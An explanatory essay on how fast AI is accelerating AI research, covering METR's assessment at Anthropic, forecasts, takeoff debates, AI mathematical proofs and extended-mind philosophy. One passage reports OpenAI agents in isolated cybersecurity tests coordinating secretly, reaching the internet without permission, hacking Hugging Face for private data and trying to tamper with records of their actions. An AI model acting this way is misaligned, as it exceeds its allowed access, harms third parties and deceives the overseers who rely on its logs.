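Anthropic also reports that Claude succeeded 76% of the time on the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Another test measures how much each new model can speed up training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and the unreleased Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody has audited these figures and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

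OpenAI's best-known figure is a hundredfold increase in the share of its research compute used for AI coding. Because a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less (own calculation). The figure measures how much OpenAI uses AI, but not how much work the AI completes.

Some of the work AI completes isn't good enough to use. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* examined AI-written solutions that had passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them.

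### Time horizons

METR also measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The longest horizon among public models was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it had reached 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year (own calculation).

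A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length, and many real jobs have no answer that a computer can check. The 27-hour figure therefore doesn't show that a company can leave the model alone for that long and expect good work.

The same proportional increase in task length doesn't always represent the same gain in ability, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them thirty. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one fairly easily, but had to improve much more to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This correction mostly affects the years before 2025, because the best models have since moved beyond the 2-to-30-minute range.

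### How much faster researchers work

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. The company's *When AI builds itself* calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the figure still implies that AI coding tools have more than doubled each researcher's output. Research output grows less than the eightfold rise in code because people write more code for each project when code is easier to produce. In a standard economic model where coding counts for a third of research, eight times as much code doubles research output (own calculation). Kwa assumes that a line of AI code is as useful as a line that people wrote before 2025. If AI uses more lines to do the same job, the gain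 is smaller. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI tools had increased the value of their work 1.4- to 2-fold and made them three times as fast. The two estimates can differ because finishing a minor task quickly increases speed more than value. When asked about different dates, the workers estimated the gain in value at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and twofold for March 2026, and expected it to reach 2.5-fold by March 2027.

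But people are bad at judging their own gains. In a 2025 experiment by Joel Becker and colleagues, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. AI has improved a lot since then, so the slowdown may be out of date, but the experiment is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be just as happy if its technical employees had no AI but did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood Research considers a gain that large very unlikely. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence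 about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and how Anthropic had framed it.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on the speed of AI progress itself is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in their Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that most such information had until then come from the companies themselves.

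The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use AI models for free.

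METR measured progress using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, comparing the rise in scores since October 2025 with the rise between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
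| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The main estimate is that Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress in one year. The 95% interval understates the uncertainty, because some other reasonable analyses give a speed-up of only 10%.

METR offers two explanations for getting a lower figure when it includes all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would mean that part of the later rise isn't real and 1.9 is too high. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, in which case 1.4 may be too low.

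METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. This would mean that AI by itself made progress about 1.7 times as fast under the main estimate, and about 1.3 times as fast under the estimate for all developers (own calculation). Other factors probably contributed more when the speed-up began in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

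Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its main conclusions, but it says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The 80% figure is especially hard to assess because the redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI.

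Anthropic was more cautious in its public August risk report, which described a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an unpublished version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a speed-up above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had also become less sure of its position because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning the models did too well for the tests to register improvement.

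The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubled pace of progress as "dramatic acceleration" if AI plausibly caused it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

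### What a doubled pace implies

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubled pace of AI progress requires a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The argument has four steps:

1. AI improves through better software and through more training compute. If software alone doubled the overall pace, software progress must have become more than twice as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about how much AI contributed, Cotra uses a range of two- to threefold.
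2. Software progress needs experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter equally, the speed-up of researchers must be the square of the speed-up in software, or four- to ninefold.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need a growing boost from AI just to keep up the new pace. After several months, the boost might have to be about tenfold.
4. Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelvefold, which is close to that figure.

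If the acceleration compounds, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The match between ten and twelve is weaker evidence than it looks, because the tenfold figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If researchers account for two-thirds of software progress instead of half, the range in step 2 falls to roughly three- to fivefold. If the starting point is METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers, step 2 gives only about threefold (own calculation). The extrapolation also assumes the next speed-up will follow from the last one.

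Sceptics can explain some of the acceleration without a feedback loop. The record of public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos Preview arrived, with no change in pace before or after. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Mythos Preview may have been an unusually large model, in which case progress might slow again once compute returned to its usual trend. It also warns that Anthropic may tune its models to its own internal benchmarks, which would inflate the models' scores.

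METR's evidence makes the single jump less likely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's newer internal models raise the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 and don't fit a trend that returned to normal after Mythos. But the 1.9 comes from Anthropic's own version of the index, so the scores could still be inflated.

The arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may also have contributed to the speed-up. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, and that reasoning models were improving two to three times as fast as other models. METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, so it includes older models as well as the first reasoning models. Part of the later speed-up could therefore come from the shift to faster-improving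 reasoning models, which began before AI did much of the research.

### A test for self-sustaining acceleration

Even a real doubling of the pace wouldn't show that an intelligence explosion had begun, because AI companies keep adding chips and staff, and their progress might slow if they stopped. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether better AI would be enough to keep progress accelerating without that growth. Their test multiplies three elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%.

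**return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of software efficiency on capability > 1**

- The return to research is the r of the earlier sections. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1, because they assume that software efficiency and research effort have been growing equally fast.
- The effect of capability on research effort is the extra effort that one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index provides. Nobody has measured it well.
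- The effect of software efficiency on capability is about 6.5.

The product is above 1 if the unknown middle factor is more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which gives the threshold of 15% more research effort per point.

The 9% estimate comes from spreading the engineers' fourfold gain over the 16 points up to Claude Opus 4.8. To pass the test over those 16 points, AI would have had to multiply research effort by e^(16 ÷ 6.5), or about 12 (own calculation).

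Anthropic's staff have since informally reported a gain of about that size, but this doesn't settle the question. Cunningham and colleagues thought even the earlier fourfold figure was very probably too high. The staff were also describing newer internal models, and the required gain rises by about 17% with each further point on the index. If those models score four points above Claude Opus 4.8, the gain would have to be about 22-fold (own calculation).

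The reports also describe how much faster people work, but the test concerns total research effort, which includes compute for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally, making people 12 times as fast increases research effort only about 3.5 times (own calculation).

The other factors in the test may be changing too. OpenAI's hundredfold increase in the share of research compute for AI coding suggests that research effort is growing much faster than before. If it grew ninefold a year while software efficiency still tripled, the return to research would be 0.5 and the threshold would rise to about 31% per point (own calculation). If software efficiency is also growing faster, the threshold would rise less.

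Cunningham and colleagues suggest a second way to estimate the middle factor that doesn't rely on asking staff. Older studies imply that one more point on the index is worth roughly as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of the AI. Multiplying that percentage by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers gives the gain in research effort per point. Even at 30%, a company would have to spend more than half its research budget this way to pass the test (own calculation). No company publishes that share, but it is probably still well below half.

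### Where the systems still fall short

AI does best at research tasks that a computer can score, and much worse at tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates the evaluation designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

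In a 2026 "shadow evaluation", AI systems wrote answers to the research questions behind researchers' own papers, and those researchers rejected the answers. OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier and have results that are simpler to check.

Debugging is another weak point. Cunningham and colleagues cite technical reports from Anthropic and OpenAI in which models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but solved few complex debugging problems. A failed optimisation attempt shows up immediately in the score, whereas debugging requires working out why something went wrong, and a misleading clue can waste days of work.

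The evidence on choosing what to study is more mixed. In a study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, experts rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with ideas from people. But when Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra had AI systems attempt four research projects on their own, the systems showed weaknesses in choosing what to do and in carrying it out. In Anthropic's own comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from half the time for the Claude models of 2025.

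If AI remains weak at this kind of work, people will have to keep doing it, which will limit how much research can speed up. But scores are changing so quickly that the shortcomings researchers recorded early in 2026 may already be out of date.

### Forecasts of automated AI research

Forecasts differ partly because they concern different events:

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
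| METR's superforecasters | August 2025 | 8% chance that effective compute will be growing three times as fast by 2029 |
| METR's panel of experts | August 2025 | 20% chance of the same event |
| Kwa | February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research and development in about 2032 |
| Jack Clark | May 2026 | 60% chance, by the end of 2028, of an AI system that could build its own successor |
| Benjamin Todd | November 2026 | AI leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year |

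The two panels took part in a pilot study, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Kwa's forecast comes from a simple eight-parameter model. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that AI does. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so he has seen evidence that outsiders haven't, but also has a stake in how people view the company.

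Some recent forecasts were too low. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted that progress in 2026 would speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. The panels' estimates may now be too low as well. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise by roughly the same amount each time effective compute doubles, so METR's main estimate implies that Anthropic's effective compute is already growing almost twice as fast as before.

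Clark's prediction could come true without the acceleration the panels considered. An AI system that built its successor only as fast as today's research teams would fit Clark's description, but effective compute would grow no faster than it does now.

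## From automated research to superintelligence

METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as they used to. Even if the pace keeps rising, it won't necessarily lead to superintelligence, which requires far exceeding the best humans in almost every intellectual field. AI that rapidly gets better at AI research might stay mediocre at diplomacy or cell biology. AI could also exceed people in different ways, some much closer to being achieved than others.

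### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of his book. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals can't.

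A million copies of one good researcher could simulate a million new materials in a day if each simulation took a day's work. The original researcher would need more than 2,700 years. But the copies would still need about 300 days to write a proof with 300 steps if each step took a day and depended on the one before.

A million copies may not amount to a superintelligence, either. Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence as one that vastly outperforms any existing thinking system across many very general fields. Existing systems include large companies and a scientific community with millions of members, so the copies would also need to be better organised or faster.

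The copies would also use up the easy ideas sooner. In the discussion below the summary, a physicist who had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, says the first measurements needed a flake and a few wires, but within years a publishable experiment required stacking flawless layers in exact positions.

One researcher working at a hundred times normal speed would finish the 300-day proof in three days and a forty-year career in less than five months. *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a fast mind can do any task at least as well as a comparable group, because it doesn't have to divide the work or spend time communicating. But the researcher would experience a one-week experiment as a wait of almost two years. Speed also may not bring new kinds of understanding. In his 1993 essay, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand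 years of dog life.

A mind that can grasp ideas no human can is the hardest case to test, because nobody can list those ideas. Bostrom thinks the three forms differ in "direct reach", the tasks each can do by itself, but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually build the others. This assumes that enough human-level thinking could produce a design for a better kind of mind, which is plausible because AI developers already train models whose abilities they can't fully explain.

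The move from AGI to superintelligence could therefore happen almost at once if it takes only greater numbers of AIs, but might take much longer if it requires better thinking. A company with expert-level AI could probably run millions of copies straight away. Chan and colleagues estimate that, after full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the AI workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

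### A loop that improves only some skills

The self-improvement loop can run on narrow capabilities, the ones that improve algorithms, while broad ones fall behind. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, broad capabilities accelerate by themselves only if:

**strength of the narrow loop + change in pass-through > 1**

The strength of the narrow loop is the percentage by which software research speeds up when software efficiency rises by 1%. Pass-through is how strongly gains in software efficiency raise broad capabilities. The change in pass-through is the percentage by which it rises or falls when software efficiency rises by 1%.

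Suppose the loop has a strength of 1.2 and the change in pass-through is −0.5. Because the loop's strength is above 1, software efficiency accelerates, and its growth rate rises by about 15% each time it doubles. But each doubling also cuts the pass-through by about 29%, so the growth rate of broad capabilities falls by about 19%. After ten doublings, software efficiency is growing four times as fast as at the start, while broad capabilities are growing only an eighth as fast (own calculation). The company would be having a software intelligence explosion while its AI improved more and more slowly at jobs like management or medicine.

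Nobody has measured this change in pass-through. Cunningham and colleagues think it could be negative if ordinary scaling is enough for AI to surpass people at improving algorithms but a shortage of data holds back its more practical skills. They expect that AI could solve long-standing puzzles in mathematics and make breakthroughs in computational chemistry while progress in messier fields stays slow.

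They also admit that real skills don't divide so neatly. An AI system that was only trying to raise benchmark scores might discover how to make models learn from very few examples or keep learning while people use them. Either discovery would help most in fields where data is scarce, so a narrow explosion could turn into a broad one.

Some forecasters expect the broad skills to follow quickly. Salvaggio quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who predicted in November 2026 that AI would match the best human AI researchers in a couple of months and the best experts in every field by 2030 or earlier. Salvaggio is sceptical because recent gains are concentrated in tasks that a computer can check.

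### What the mathematical proofs of 2026 show

The strongest evidence of superhuman work comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

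AI resolved other famous problems in the same few months. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly better approximations than the standard ones are extremely hard to compute. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026) reports that in December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology.

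The best mathematicians had tried and failed to solve these problems, so AI now exceeds them on this kind of work. People still contributed to at least the Riemann proof. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

It is harder to say which form of superintelligence the proofs resemble. They are consistent with AI that thinks better than people, and also with AI that thinks about as well but much faster and in greater numbers. Reading the original Riemann proof at ten seconds a line would take one person more than twenty years of full-time work, but a 76,000-line version that appeared five days later would take about five weeks (own calculation). If people can come to understand a proof, enough fast, human-level thinkers might have found it too. Moshkovitz's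 remark suggests real inventiveness, but human mathematicians also invent new constructions.

They also come from an unusually favourable field. Each problem is stated precisely, and a computer can check the answer without anyone running an experiment first. Models can be trained on enormous numbers of similar problems. Mathematicians had already chosen the questions and knew that the answers would matter.

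A city government that asks AI for a better school system has none of these advantages. It might wait ten years to see how the pupils turned out, and it couldn't repeat the decade with a different plan. AI might still give excellent advice, because it has learned from so much human writing and some reasoning skills may carry over from mathematics. Chan and colleagues also cite signs of better judgement, in research where AI systems in some situations predicted more accurately than experts which research ideas would work. But those predictions, too, concerned ideas that researchers could test fairly soon. The proofs are very weak evidence of how well AI would do in fields where nobody can test ideas that quickly.

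### When a measure runs to infinity

A single score can hide this unevenness. Ord shows that some measures of ability could reach infinity without the AI becoming superintelligent. Engineers often measure reliability by the mean time between failures, the average time a system runs before it makes a mistake. Reliability can also be measured as the percentage of tasks the system completes correctly. In the table, failures occur at random but at a constant average rate (own calculation).

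| Mean time between failures | Success rate on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37% |
| 10 hours | 90% |
| 100 hours | 99% |
| 1,000 hours | 99.9% |
| Infinite | 100% |

The system's value in the first column rises to infinity, while its value in the second rises slowly from 99% to 100%. An AI that only does tax returns is very useful if it never makes a mistake, but perfect accuracy doesn't enable it to do other tasks.

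Ord compares this to a problem in physics. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild published a mathematical description of a black hole in which some terms became infinite at the edge. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came only from his choice of coordinates, and that nothing physical becomes infinite there.

METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like mean time between failures. If failures came at a constant rate, a 27-hour horizon would mean a success rate of about 97.5% on one-hour tasks, and an infinite horizon would raise that rate by only 2.5 percentage points (own calculation). Ord notes that a system with an infinite horizon could still lack creativity, or the ability to learn as it works or from only a few examples. Another system might solve much harder problems with less compute.

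The same caution applies to software efficiency, which most models of an intelligence explosion track. Even with unlimited compute, today's kinds of AI might not excel in fields where no program can rate their work. To tell whether superintelligence had arrived, we would therefore need evidence from many fields, including slow ones, rather than one rising curve.

### A sudden jump or a fast climb

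AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, summarises Bostrom's scale for how long the transition to superintelligence might take. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

Yudkowsky has long expected a sudden takeoff, within weeks or even hours, in which one project gets far ahead of the rest of the world. *Hard takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) compares an AI that rewrites its own methods to an investor who reinvests the interest from bonds and so earns more each year. Yudkowsky argues that this self-improvement should either fade quickly or "go FOOM", his term for an extremely rapid explosion. A takeoff slow enough for people to follow would require returns to diminish at just the right rate, which he thinks is unlikely. He also expected a sudden jump in progress once AI understood AI theory as well as researchers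 do.

Readers objected that if the path was too irregular to calculate, as Yudkowsky said, he couldn't rule out a takeoff that lasts years. Yudkowsky answered that we don't need to know exactly where an asteroid will go to estimate how small a target it would have to hit, and that human timescales are a small target among all possible speeds. One reader replied that AI starts out on human timescales because people build it and it depends on the human economy for parts.

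So far that reader has been right. AI does a substantial share of Anthropic's research, and over about a year progress has roughly doubled in speed instead of fading or exploding. OpenAI and Google also report using AI in almost all of their technical work, so the change isn't confined to one project. Yudkowsky's prediction is mainly about AI that no longer needs human researchers, so a jump could still come later, but it would follow years of visible progress at several companies.

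In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) expected continuous progress instead. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build slightly worse versions of AGI first, and these would already transform the world. His position is often called "slow takeoff", and his test for it is that world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The name is misleading, because this would be a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale and far faster than any growth in modern history. AI Impacts found that slower doublings of world output have probably always come before faster ones, except in prehistory or very early history, before 3000 BC.

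*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI could also improve gradually and still fail the test for a slow takeoff. While the AI part of the economy is small, even very fast growth in it adds little to world output. Suppose the AI part grows at a constant rate and the rest of the world economy grows by 3% a year. If the AI part triples every year, world output more than doubles in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff counts as slow. If the AI part grows fivefold every year, world output rises by only about half in those four years, so the takeoff counts as fast (own calculation).

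The evidence from 2026 supports Christiano's view that AI progress is continuous. Each generation of AI has been useful before the next one arrived, and AI companies' revenue has kept growing. His prediction that AI would transform the world before AGI looks weaker, because most executives surveyed still saw no effect on their firms. If AGI came in the next two years, the world economy would probably look quite ordinary beforehand.

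Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea of a takeoff. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned buildings and working methods around them. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between new AI methods, the products companies build with them, and adoption by people and organisations, which they expect to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They also doubt that AI will far outperform trained people with good tools in most real-world intellectual work, because they think human limits matter too little there to allow such a gap.

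That doubt is hard to maintain for mathematics after the proofs of 2026. AI companies have also adopted AI much faster than factories adopted electricity, and their research is the part of the economy that would have to speed up first in an intelligence explosion. The executives' answers, however, are what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict for everyone else. Their account works better as a forecast of AI's effects outside the laboratory than as a reason to think AI's abilities will level off.

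Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), three researchers at Google, argue in the *Science* article *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that the familiar picture of one mind improving itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong. They think earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of organising minds. Language let people build on what earlier generations knew, and writing let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any member could. A Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without understanding the economy they supported. The researchers expect the next intelligence explosion to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents in constantly changing groups.

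Evans and colleagues find a similar pattern inside single models. When reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 work on hard problems, they produce something like a debate between different points of view, although their developers rewarded them only for accuracy. The researchers strengthened this debate in experiments and concluded that it accounts for the models' advantage on hard problems.

Some events of 2026 fit this account. A mathematician and an AI worked together to produce the Riemann proof. Chan and colleagues describe a more worrying case, in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their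 actions.

Evans and colleagues conclude that governments should worry less about preventing a single dominant mind, which may never exist, and more about building institutions that give AI agents defined roles, like those of judge and jury. But a society of agents could itself be a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. The agents could all be copies of one model, and one company could own them all, so an intelligence explosion that took this social form could still put enormous power in a few hands.

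### Abilities and their effects

Chan and colleagues accept that even generally superhuman AI might not greatly accelerate technological progress, because scientific experiments take time, new materials need supply chains and companies have to comply with regulations.

A superintelligent system might design a better battery in an afternoon, but engineers would still have to charge and discharge it thousands of times to see how it aged, though a good simulation might replace some of the tests. Mining companies would have to open new mines if the design needed more of a rare metal, and carmakers would have to rebuild their production lines. Better planning and robots could shorten each stage, but the first cars with the new battery might still take years.

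Cunningham and colleagues warn that laws, regulators and democratic procedures may also lag behind rapidly improving AI, and that people in power could use the gap to capture those institutions. They think faster change may harm workers more, as some economists believe happened when Chinese imports surged into the United States.

These delays don't slow all effects equally. AI could find and exploit software flaws almost immediately, although it could also help defenders repair them. Defenders face a harder task in biology. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine.

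## What it would mean to merge with a machine

Kurzweil expects people to merge with these increasingly capable machines, but "merging" can mean anything from relying on a phone to living on as software. These possibilities differ in how closely the machine is joined to the body and how much of the thinking it does.

| Kind of merger | Example | Where the machine is | What it adds to the thinking |
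|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tools | A notebook or a chatbot | Separate from the body | Anything from storing an address to writing a whole argument |
| Wearable aids | Glasses that display directions | On the body | Mostly information for the wearer to use |
| Implants | A device that reads or stimulates the brain | Beside living brain tissue | So far, mostly signals for movement, speech or the senses |
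| Replacement of brain parts | A chip that does the job of a group of neurons | In place of living brain tissue | Whatever the lost tissue did |
| Whole brain emulation | A detailed copy of a brain running as software | In a computer, with no living brain involved | All of it |

A machine's distance from the brain doesn't determine how much of a person's thinking it does. A paralysed person who moves a cursor with a brain implant still does all the thinking, while a lawyer who has a chatbot write a legal argument leaves most of the thinking to a computer hundreds of miles away.

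The word "cyborg" was originally about regulating the body and had little to do with thinking. Clynes and Kline (1960), in *Cyborgs and Space*, proposed it for a person whose body incorporates devices that extend its automatic self-regulation, so that the person can live in a new environment. They compared an astronaut who took an earthly atmosphere into space to a fish that took water onto land, and thought it would be better to adapt the astronaut. For example, a sensor could measure blood pressure and compare it with the right value for the conditions, and a pump under the skin could release a drug to correct the difference. Researchers had already put such pumps in rats. The devices would work without conscious attention, leaving the astronaut "free to explore, to create, to think, and to feel". Someone with diabetes whose glucose sensor and insulin pump work together automatically comes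 close to this definition, but has an ordinary mind.

### Otto and his notebook

Whether people can merge with an outside tool depends on where the mind ends. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues that it doesn't have to end at the skull. One example is the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape in the imagination takes about a second, while choosing and pressing a button to rotate it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds. If a player had a brain implant that rotated shapes as fast as the button does, using it would seem to be a way of thinking, just as using the imagination is. The button does the same computation as the implant, so it seems that using the button should count as thinking too. This reasoning follows the parity principle, which holds that a process outside the head is part of thinking if it would count as thinking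 inside the head.

The best-known example is about beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he always carries a notebook in which he writes whatever he learns. He looks up the address in it and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the information was in her memory. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because his notebook does the job of a memory. Otto could lose the notebook, and he can't read it in the shower, but memory has similar limits, since Inga could lose hers to drink or a surgeon's mistake and can't consult it while she is asleep.

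They list four features that make the notebook part of Otto's mind:

1. He rarely acts without consulting it when it might be relevant.
2. He can get the information easily.
3. He trusts the information automatically.
4. He consciously accepted the information in the past, which is why it is there.

They are less sure that the fourth is necessary. A phone's contact list can have all four, since its owner typed in the numbers and uses them without questioning them.

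A chatbot fits less well. Its answers are often new to the user, so the user can't have accepted them in the past. Automatic trust is also a problem, because chatbots can sound confident when they are wrong. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) therefore concludes that people who use a chatbot well are consulting it, not extending their minds with it. This means that a user who believes every answer comes closer to merging with a chatbot than a careful user does.

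Those four features concern beliefs, but a chatbot might instead be part of someone's reasoning. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) describes some later versions of the theory that don't require a tool to work like part of the brain. The tool can do something the brain can't, as long as the thinking emerges from the person and the tool working together. An engineer who develops a design through two hours of discussion with a chatbot might meet this condition, but a student who pastes in an essay question and hands in the answer probably wouldn't.

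*Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes Clark's claim that the organism remains the core of extended thinking and "currently the most active element". That describes Otto well. But when an AI agent turns a one-line instruction into a week's work, the person is no longer the most active element, and it seems more natural to say that they have delegated the thinking.

So some phone and chatbot users may already have merged with their machines in this sense. But the same argument covers people who do long multiplication with pen and paper, so this kind of merger is centuries old and can't be the next stage of AI. *Instrumental succession* uses the word even more broadly, calling human-AI merger "a present reality" because language models are built from human thought. By that standard, even people who have never touched a computer have merged with AI. Like Kurzweil's decision to count future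 machines as human, this definition makes the claim true, but we learn nothing from it about what will happen to anyone.

### Whether being coupled is enough

*Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, by Adams and Aizawa, opens with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They accuse defenders of the extended mind of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", the mistake of inferring that one thing is part of another because the two interact closely. The nerves that control a muscle, for example, aren't part of the muscle.

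They hold that an object is part of the mind only if the right kind of process goes on in it. They argue that thinking must involve content that doesn't get its meaning from convention. The words in Otto's notebook get their meaning from how English speakers use them, but nobody had to agree on what the activity in Inga's neurons would mean. They also argue that electronic devices process information differently from brains, which is why phones and personal computers couldn't use language or recognise faces in varied conditions. Phones and computers can now do both, so that evidence is out of date, although the way they do it may still be very different from the way a brain does.

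Clark (2006), in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, replies that the two sides have largely misunderstood each other. He argues that an object such as a pencil or notebook, which is neither cognitive nor non-cognitive by itself, can become a working part of a system that thinks. He doesn't claim that the object itself thinks. A single neuron doesn't believe anything either, but it is still part of a mind. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, adds that the objection works only if we already know where the thinking system ends, which is the question in dispute. She also points out that Adams and Aizawa don't require every part of a thought process to have non-conventional content, so Otto's brain could supply the content they do require.

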